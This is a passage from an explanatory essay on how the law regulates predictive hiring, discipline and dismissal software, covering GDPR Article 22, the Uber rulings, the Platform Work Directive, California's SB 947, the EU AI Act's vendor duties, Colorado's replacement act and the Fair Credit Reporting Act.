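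Kaestner and Wang blame weak enforcement for the lack of effect. In the Minneapolis area, 21% of businesses still had the question about criminal records on their forms in 2016, despite the law. But weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the chains in Agan and Starr's experiment mostly complied. The share of applications with the question fell from 36.6% to 3.6%, and the racial gap grew at the chains that removed it. The experiment is good evidence that some employers rely on race when they can't see an applicant's criminal record. The employment studies are much weaker evidence that this reduced the number of Black men in work, and the larger survey suggests that it may not have.

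### Credit checks give a mixed answer

Credit-check laws are closer to a complete ban than to a delay, and a ban might work differently. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) found that the laws raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, especially in government and in better-paid jobs. But employers began asking for more education and experience in job advertisements, and Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling-to-low credit did relatively worse.

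*Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that new vacancies in the average county fell by about 12% relative to trend after a state passed a ban. They fell more in counties where more residents had poor credit but did not fall in exempt occupations, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the drop. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since this one counts openings and the other counts people in work. Still, it is hard to believe that poor areas gained jobs while employers there cut vacancies sharply, unless residents found work elsewhere.

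*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Supporters had expected the bans to help Black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average. The explanation depends on how precise the employer's other information is. For example, a Black woman and a white man may both be good applicants who pay their bills on time. If interviewers can recognise his ability but are bad at judging hers, the credit report is her best chance to stand out. Once a law removes it, she looks like an average applicant, while he can still impress in the interview.

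An earlier version of *Deleting a Signal* also estimates that bans on credit checks raised involuntary departures among newly hired Black workers by 4 percentage points. If credit reports gave employers no useful information, banning them shouldn't have increased these departures. This weakens the argument for the bans based on inaccuracy, but doesn't affect the argument based on fairness.

Adding a predictor can have the opposite effect from banning one. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Abigail Wozniak in which drug testing raised Black employment by 7 to 30%, apparently because applicants who didn't use drugs could now prove it. They also cite David Autor and David Scarborough's study of a retail chain that introduced a personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the racial mix of new staff did not change and the new staff were more productive. Whether a ban helps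 a group therefore depends on both the group's average score and what employers believed about the group before they had the test.

### Can software rebuild what the law removes?

The employers in the callback experiment guessed badly about who had a conviction. A GED, the certificate for people who didn't finish high school, is a much stronger sign of a conviction than race is. In the survey data that Agan and Starr used, 43% of young men with a GED and no college degree had a conviction by the age of 25, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. Among men without college degrees, the shares were 29.4% for Black men and 24.7% for white men. Yet employers gave the GED almost no weight, even after they removed the question about convictions from their application forms.

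Software trained on past records would probably use a GED as a predictor of a conviction. It might then rely less on race than the managers did, but it would also be better at getting round the law. Suppose 100 men with a GED and 400 with a diploma apply. At the survey's rates, 43 of the first group and 72 of the second have convictions. A program that rejected everyone with a GED would exclude 43 of the 115 men with convictions without access to any criminal record, along with 57 men without convictions. With more predictors, such as gaps between jobs, the program could find more of the 115 and might wrongly exclude fewer of the others.

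Proxies can replace a banned predictor without anyone intending it. Suppose a retailer's vendor has a model that predicts which applicants will later lose their jobs for stealing, and New York's law forces the vendor to delete credit history. The vendor then refits the model to the remaining data. If debt helped to predict those dismissals, and postcodes and job gaps are correlated with debt, the new model will give postcodes and job gaps some of the weight that credit history used to have. New York's definition of credit history covers such things as accounts, late payments, debts and bankruptcies, but not postcodes, so the retailer would probably be complying with the law.

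Whether the law has failed depends on its purpose. Deleting the data has largely kept employers from reading people's bills. But if the law was meant to stop people from losing out on jobs because of debt, the substitute partly defeats that purpose, and people without debts may now lose out too if they live near people who have them.

A law that bans a purpose doesn't have to list every predictor that could serve it. It could forbid employers to screen applicants for signs of financial trouble, whether those signs came from a credit report, a postcode or a source legislators hadn't anticipated. The employer's purpose would still be hard to prove. The polygraph act takes this approach only in part, since it forbids employers to use certain devices to judge honesty but not to judge it by other means.

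Agan and Starr needed thousands of invented applicants to reveal a pattern in managers' decisions. Software is easier to test for such patterns, because a regulator with access to a model could feed it real applicants' data and check how closely its scores followed their credit histories. The regulator would need those histories, so a law that banned an input would have to let someone keep that data for testing.

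The older laws are a weaker guide to predictions that an employer doesn't need to make. A shop with a vacancy has to choose someone, so a manager who loses one signal will look for another. But an employer barred from forecasting union support can do without the forecast, and a delivery company barred from estimating each courier's lowest acceptable wage can offer them all the same rate. The quitting score is more like hiring. If the retailer has 50 training places for 500 cashiers, its managers must still choose, and without the score they may pass over students and young mothers because they expect them to leave. A ban on the score would not stop managers from guessing, but a rule against choosing trainees by how long they are likely to stay would cover both the score and the guess.

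## Does requiring a human decision protect workers?

Many laws let an employer use a prediction but require a person to make the final decision. This has been the EU's general rule for important decisions since 2018, and California will apply a narrower version to discipline and dismissal from July 2027. A human decision protects a worker if the person making it has evidence that the software lacked and is free to disagree with the prediction. Without those conditions, the person may do little more than approve what the software predicted.

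### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal does both, and the regulation's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as another example.

There are three exceptions. An employer may automate a decision if that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators think employees are almost never free to refuse. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

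European data protection authorities warn against avoiding Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", in guidance that Adams-Prassl (2025) reproduces in *Should we ban automated decisions?* A manager who routinely applies scores without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

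### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

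The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

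OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) suggests that the ruling may bar employers from sorting staff for promotion by algorithm if managers only rubber-stamp the result. Suppose the retailer's managers receive a list of 500 cashiers with high quitting scores and drop 490 of them from the training scheme. The score has then probably determined the outcome, even if the managers signed off on it. If they dropped 300, the answer would be much less clear, because the CJEU did not define "strongly". It is also uncertain whether losing a training place is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Adams-Prassl thinks the ruling has added to the confusion about what the article covers.

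### Uber's symbolic reviews

Two Dutch courts reached different conclusions about Uber's human review of suspected fraud by drivers. Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of its risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). The reviewers worked remotely from Krakow, TaxiPoint reported, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. Uber also had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

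Four drivers challenged the closure of their Uber accounts, and three won. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court found real human involvement plausible in the fourth case because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. It is sensible to look for an interview, since the driver may have information that the software lacks, but an interview doesn't show that any answer could have saved the account.

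The interviewed driver also lost the claim to an explanation, because the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. It ordered Uber to tell the other drivers which factors it had considered and how it weighted them, and rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, an employer that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain the algorithm to the worker. Uber was slow to explain itself even to the drivers who won, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

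In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed others over low customer ratings. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and plans to appeal. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over ratings in 2021.

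The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but it offers little guidance on how good a review must be, because the authority found no human involvement in these decisions. The 2023 ruling is more useful to an employer that already has reviewers and wants to know if they do enough.

Article 22 may also cover decisions less drastic than closing an account. In a Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants use Article 22 to challenge how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. An app makes such decisions many times a day, and it is hard to imagine a person reviewing each one.

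### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The new text would have let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. The proposal would have removed an argument now open to rejected applicants, that automation was not "necessary" because the employer could have had someone read their applications.

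National governments have been reluctant to change Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) set out revisions to the proposal in February. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a Council draft no longer seemed to contain the changes to that article, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed. The Council's draft is only a negotiating position, since the European Parliament must also agree, but OnLabor was still describing the existing prohibition as the law in mid-November.

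### Stricter rules for platforms

For the most serious decisions, the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), avoids the argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. It makes no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

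Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection is valuable because a reviewer who keeps overruling an expensive system may become unpopular with her employer. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use.

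Article 11 applies after the decision. A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported so, unlike the Dutch interviewee, she keeps this right even if a person made the decision. She can also discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform has to correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

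### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

Under section 1522(b) of California's law, SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses.

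Section 1522(c) bars the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other grounds.

The employee then has two ways to find out what happened. Under section 1522(d), she can request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. This does not include the weight given to each item or the score. Section 1524 requires a separate written notice, in plain language, when the employer tells her the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact, explain her right to the description and state that retaliation is illegal.

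All these duties except the ban on sole reliance apply only when the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a word the law does not define. An employer that treats a score as one of several factors owes the employee no corroboration, description or notice, so she may never learn that there was a score to challenge. If she finds out and brings a claim over the review, section 1526.1(c) requires the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But she must first show that the employer used the system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" looks like a remnant of the earlier versions that covered app workers. An employer could argue that an ordinary dismissal is neither disciplinary nor a deactivation, though a court would probably reject that argument.

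The rules on sole and primary reliance also apply only to discipline and dismissal. A California retailer could use the quitting score alone to decide who gets training without breaking section 1522(b).

### One dismissal, reviewed in two ways

Suppose the retailer uses software in California to estimate which cashiers are stealing through fake refunds. In October 2027 the software flags Dana, who processed 14 refunds without receipts in a month, while the average cashier processed four. The retailer wants to dismiss her mainly because of the flag.

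| Duty | Compliance in form | Compliance in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborate the output | A personnel officer checks that the refund log shows 14 refunds | The officer checks the rota and camera footage, and asks Dana about the refunds |
| Describe her data | A list of the 14 refunds | The same list, with the period and the comparison with other cashiers |
| Send the notice | A standard letter with the officer's contact details | A letter from an officer who can explain the decision and reopen the case |

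The rota shows that on most evenings Dana works at the returns desk, where customers without receipts go. The careful officer finds this out in an hour, but the careless one takes two minutes and only confirms the log's undisputed accuracy, so Dana loses her job.

The careless review may well be legal, because section 1522(b) expressly allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the data that produced the output. The retailer would have to drop the flag if its officer found it misleading, but an officer who looks only at the refund log is unlikely to discover that. In Amsterdam, a review that ignored other evidence and never gave Dana a hearing would probably look symbolic.

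*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That is good practice, but the law lists those sources as options, so the firm's advice goes further than the law seems to require.

Whether a review catches the software's errors depends on the evidence the officer checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cashiers are stealing, and the software flags eight of them along with 40 of the 990 honest ones. Of the 48 flagged cashiers, only one in six is guilty. An officer who compares each flag with the same log the software used will confirm all 48, because the refunds really happened. The review removes no errors, but every file now records that a human corroborated the flag.

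If the officer uses the footage, which is separate evidence, it might support the accusation against seven of the eight thieves and, misleadingly, against four of the 40 honest cashiers. The retailer would then dismiss 11 people, four of them wrongly. That is still too many, which is a good reason to ask the cashiers as well, but the careless review would have led to 40 wrongful dismissals. The careless review does take far less time. At two minutes a file, the 48 reviews take less than two hours, compared with 48 hours if each takes an hour.

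Employers also have an odd incentive to investigate carefully, because doing so can free them from disclosure duties. If the officer investigates Dana thoroughly and dismisses her because of the footage, the retailer can say that it relied primarily on the footage. It would then not have to notify her or describe the data, even though the software had singled her out.

Corroboration also works better for accusations than for forecasts. A witness can help establish whether Dana faked a refund last month. But if the retailer wanted to dismiss her because she was likely to resign next spring, no footage could confirm that she would. The officer could only check that her absences and shift changes were recorded correctly, or add their own guess.

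### Do reviewers catch bad recommendations?

Experiments suggest that people often follow bad advice from software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs designed to be of similar quality. Some had recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor. Someone deciding whether to dismiss a real colleague might take more care than participants choosing between invented applicants. But a backlog of files, or a boss who had paid for the software, might also make that person rely on it more.

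Better software can make human reviewers less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs to assess and randomly varied the quality of the AI helping them. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Strict accuracy standards may therefore weaken human review, since a reviewer who has seen the software get 50 cases right has less reason to study the next one.

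People may not trust software any more than they trust other advisers. In two Dutch experiments with 605 and 904 participants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). In the larger experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. If the problem is deference to advice in general, another reviewer may not help Dana much when that person sees the previous officer's conclusion before the evidence. It would be better for the reviewer to study the rota and footage before seeing the flag.

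Reviewers can also be wrong when they overrule the software. In the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner the people they hired left. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of reviewers' work. If they never override the system, they are probably rubber-stamping, but a high rate could mean that they are correcting mistakes or making new ones. An employer could learn more by mixing in old cases that it knows the software got wrong among the real ones, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

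Adams-Prassl concludes that research on human oversight does not support a general ban on automated decisions, and that adding a person sometimes makes the result worse. He refers to the "MABA-MABA trap", which the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that pairing people with machines will combine their strengths, when it may combine their weaknesses. The experiments support his caution, but most concern hiring, where a reviewer sees only a file. In a dismissal, the reviewer can talk to someone who has worked there for years.

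### A ban, a review or a right to accuracy?

Adams-Prassl would require a human decision only for dismissal. He and his Oxford colleagues give three reasons in a 2023 article included with his discussion paper: dismissal is uniquely harmful, employment law already has to identify when it happens, and the exceptions in Article 22 leave it unclear whether employers may automate dismissal. They also argue that if the law required a human for every decision about shifts and tasks, reviewers would tire and start approving everything.

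This is a good argument for a narrow ban, but an employer that can't dismiss Dana automatically might still let software cut her hours until she leaves. A ban for ordinary employees could help prevent that by borrowing the Platform Work Directive's phrase about decisions of "equivalent detriment". The ban's effect also depends heavily on what counts as meaningful human involvement. If spending two minutes with the refund log is enough, the ban would not have saved Dana's job.

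A right to review works differently because it lets the worker add what she knows. Dana could explain that she works at the returns desk, and a reviewer with the rota could confirm it in minutes. But she has to request the review after she has lost her job, and the reviewer works for the company that dismissed her. Workers who fear a bad reference or don't understand the notice may never request one. Even under the directive's two-week limit, a courier could lose two weeks' income because of an obvious mistake.

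Adams-Prassl proposes a right to accurate decisions that includes a review but also covers the validity of the method. The 2023 article gives the example of a worker who gets a formal warning because of a performance score. She could have the warning corrected if the system uses inappropriate criteria, even if the data about her are correct.

That would help Dana, who would gain nothing from a right to correct her data because all 14 refunds were real. Her complaint is that the software compares cashiers at the returns desk with everyone else. If she proved it, the retailer would have to withdraw her dismissal, and it would know that the same fault affected every cashier who had worked at that desk. A review of her case alone could end with an apology while the software kept flagging her colleagues.

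Proving it would be difficult because Dana would need to know how the software makes the comparison, and the description of her own data provided under California's law would not tell her. Her employer may not know either if it bought the software. For an accusation like hers, the most useful addition to the law would be to require employers to hear the employee and check evidence from outside the system before dismissing her. That would cost her less than a dispute over statistics, and it would catch the mistake while she still had a job.

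## What must vendors do before they sell a system?

If Dana's employer bought the software that flagged her, it may not know that the software compares cashiers at the returns desk with everyone else. The vendor knows or could find out, because it chose the target and the training data. It can also correct a mistake once for all its customers. Pymetrics, whose hiring games Bommasani and colleagues studied, served 156 employers. If only employers had to test such products, all 156 would have had to run their own tests, and few would have had the access or expertise to do it well.

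Buyers also struggle to judge quality, so a vendor that skips careful testing saves money and may not lose sales. A legal minimum removes that advantage. The EU's minimum is the most demanding, but it does not apply to employment systems until 2 December 2027. Colorado and California rules that start in January 2027 require much less of vendors. A 1970 US federal law already covers firms that sell reports on job applicants.

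### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on vendors of "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. At work, these are recruiting and selecting people, deciding their terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating them. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives job matching and ranking tools as examples. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the Commission also presumes background-check scores and shift-scheduling algorithms to be high-risk. The quitting score would almost certainly qualify if its vendor sells it for decisions about individual staff. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU.

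The vendor starts with risk management under Article 9. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them to an acceptable level, and repeat this process throughout the product's life. An employer dropping high scorers from a training scheme is surely foreseeable. But the article covers only risks the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers technical information, so a warning in the manual might be enough.

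Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must check the data for bias and take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. That last requirement addresses the problem in the Mexican study, where each firm's hiring model was useless at the other two. A vendor that trained its score in call centres would find it hard to justify selling the same score to offices. But the requirement covers the kind of setting rather than each customer, so it doesn't guarantee that the score works at a particular retailer.

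Checking for racial bias requires data on race, which European privacy law normally restricts. The Act lets vendors use such data to find and correct bias only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, extended that permission to employers but did not require them to test for bias.

Article 11 also requires the vendor to write a technical file that regulators can inspect, although small and medium-sized firms, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically. These logs could help reconstruct why the system flagged Dana, but the Act doesn't require logs from employment systems to contain the data behind each score.

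The instructions that Article 13 requires are the part of the vendor's documentation that an employer is most likely to read. In them, the vendor must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For a score that predicts resignations, a useful vendor would also warn that where only 5% of staff resign, five out of six employees flagged may not do so. The Act doesn't require this warning. The vendor chooses the measure of accuracy, so it could report an AUC of 0.80 and leave the employer to work out how many flags would be wrong.

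Article 14 requires vendors to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and overriding it. Some remedies for careless review depend on the vendor. For example, only the vendor can easily build a screen that shows a personnel officer Dana's rota before it shows the flag.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Any single minimum would be hard to defend, because the tolerable error rate depends on how the employer uses the score. But without one, the vendor is the first to judge what is appropriate.

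The vendor also makes the final check before sale. For employment systems, Article 43 of the European Union regulation provides for "internal control", which means that the vendor compares its own procedures and technical file with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the regulation provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore usually mean that the vendor has approved its own product. This approval still has some value, because a regulator can later demand the file and compare it with what the vendor signed, but the vendor has an obvious reason to judge borderline cases in its own favour.

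The vendor must also register the system in a public EU database and upload the instructions for use. A union could then look up the system's declared accuracy without asking the employer. After the sale, the vendor must keep collecting data on how the system performs. Only the vendor could notice the same fault at many employers, but the Act does not specifically require it to check whether its customers are all rejecting the same people.

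### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts software on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces. The software may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured documents into structured data, such as moving the contents of CVs into a table.

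A vendor can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, which includes predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Nearly every predictive algorithm used at work does this, so calling a ranking of applicants "preparatory" doesn't exempt it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rule out two other ways for vendors to avoid the high-risk classification. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A vendor also can't split a product into modules and claim that each does only a small task, if the modules together influence the decision. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May.

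A forecast about groups may still avoid the duties. A map like the one Whole Foods used may not match any use on the Annex III list. Even if it does, it rates stores, so it probably doesn't profile anyone if it evaluates no individual. According to the European Commission, classification also depends on the purpose the vendor defines, but the Act counts sales material as well as the manual as evidence of that purpose.

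Vendors decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their assessment before selling, register the system and show the assessment to any authority that asks. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises companies to read the conditions narrowly. The summer's amendments removed the summary of the vendor's reasons from the registration form, so the claim is harder for outsiders to check. A union, for example, can see which condition a vendor relied on but not why the vendor thinks it applies.

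### When the duties start

News reports give conflicting dates, partly because different parts of the Act start at different times. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when much of the rest of the Act still starts to apply. Regulation 2026/1744, published nine days before that date, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the same dates.

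The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A vendor that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Vendors therefore have little official guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means for a hiring tool.

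Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union regulation, one lawful sale exempts every later copy of the same type and model. A vendor could sell its first quitting score in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes employers, so a retailer using the old score would also be exempt from the Act's duties towards its staff. The bans in Article 5 still apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline.

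This discourages vendors from fixing serious flaws, because a vendor that changes its design to do so may then have to comply with the whole Act. The effect may fade fairly quickly, because most such software changes often. But the regulation doesn't specify whether refitting a model to new data counts as a significant change, or whether a model trained separately for each customer is a new system each time. How much the exemption helps products like those of pymetrics and the Mexican platform will depend on the answers.

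### Colorado replaces a duty of care with paperwork

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI act that would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the new law.

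The new law mainly requires a vendor to inform its customers. The vendor must describe the system's intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of training data "to the extent known", and known limitations. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and the information an employer needs for its notices to workers. It must keep records for three years and report any later material updates.

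The replacement dropped the duty of care. Vendors also no longer have to publish a statement about their AI, notify the attorney general or run processes to deal with algorithmic discrimination, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the new law dropped the requirements for annual impact assessments and risk management programmes, after critics said the original act would stifle innovation.

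The remaining rules do not require vendors to test their systems. A vendor that has never compared its error rates for men and women has no known difference to disclose, so a law that covers only what vendors know can reward them for not testing. Not testing would have been much harder to defend under the original duty of care. Discrimination law still gives vendors some reason to test, because the new law confirms that they can be liable for unlawful discrimination that their systems help to cause.

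The law also divides liability between the vendor and the employer. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 40% at fault and the employer 60%. The vendor would owe $40,000 and the employer $60,000. The law does not itself make either company responsible for the other's share, so if the vendor went bankrupt, the applicant might never receive the vendor's $40,000. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the vendor had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to make the other cover its share of liability for the discrimination, although either may buy insurance.

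The Colorado law applies only where a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or narrowing the options. This test covers much more than the "primarily" test in California's SB 947. A Colorado employer that gives a score a quarter of the weight in a dismissal is probably covered, while a Californian employer could say that it relied mainly on other evidence. The Colorado test is still open to dispute when a manager claims that she would have made the same decision without the score. The attorney general may write rules to clarify the test, including presumptions.

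Workers receive a notice before an employer uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, they get within 30 days a plain-language description of the system's role. They can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, and they can correct inaccurate data, though not a prediction or a score. They can also request human review, which the employer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer has to consider the available primary evidence and may not just default to the system's output. An officer who looked only at Dana's refund log would probably fail that standard.

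The law's exclusions may matter more than the rights it grants. It doesn't count activities relating to fraud prevention technology as consequential decisions, and the retailer could argue that this exclusion covers software that looks for fake refunds. If a court agreed, neither the vendor nor the retailer would have any obligations under this law over Dana's dismissal. The law also excludes routine scheduling that doesn't affect pay or access to work. It covers employment opportunities that create or may create an employment relationship, which doesn't obviously include a training place for someone who already has a job.

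### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency instead places most duties on the business that makes the decision. Its rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 and cover hiring, pay, the allocation of work, promotion, suspension and dismissal. The employer must give notice in advance, explain on request how the system reached its result, and let people opt out unless an exception applies.

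One exception to the opt-out requirement works like a weak accuracy standard. An employer need not offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the system solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer therefore has a reason to demand evidence from its vendor. A score that predicts whether an applicant will quit may not qualify, however accurate it is, because someone who is able to do a job may still leave it. The employer could also avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

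Employers that use these systems must also write a risk assessment, and they have until the end of 2027 for uses that began before 2026. A business that trained a system on personal data and supplies it for such decisions must give its customers the facts they need for their assessments, but the rules don't require it to run new tests.

They also have a large gap because they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a manager understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Having such a manager review the output does not change a system's classification under the AI Act.

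### An older model for firms that sell reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that collect or evaluate information about people and sell the resulting reports. It covers reports used for hiring, promotion and retention as well as for loans, whether software or a clerk compiled them.

The company must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Before obtaining a report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing and get her permission. If it intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can dispute an entry for free, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. If the company breaks the law, she can sue, which neither Colorado's new act nor California's automated-decision rules let her do.

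Applicants who see the report before the decision is final can point out errors while the job is still open, such as a database confusing them with someone else. A report can be wrong even if the company has obeyed the law, because the company only has to follow reasonable procedures.

The law fits predictive scores less well because "accuracy" refers to information about the person, not to forecasts based on it. A reporting company doesn't have to include risk scores or predictors when someone asks for her file. She would be more likely to see the score if it were part of a report that an employer was about to use against her.

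It is also unclear which vendors count as reporting companies. A vendor that combines records from many sources and sells employers a score for each applicant looks much like a traditional agency, while one that supplies software for employers to run on their own personnel files does not. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that the law can cover algorithmic scores sold for employment decisions. The bureau withdrew that advice in May 2025, but the statute hasn't changed, and applicants have begun to raise the question in court.

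### One rejection under four laws

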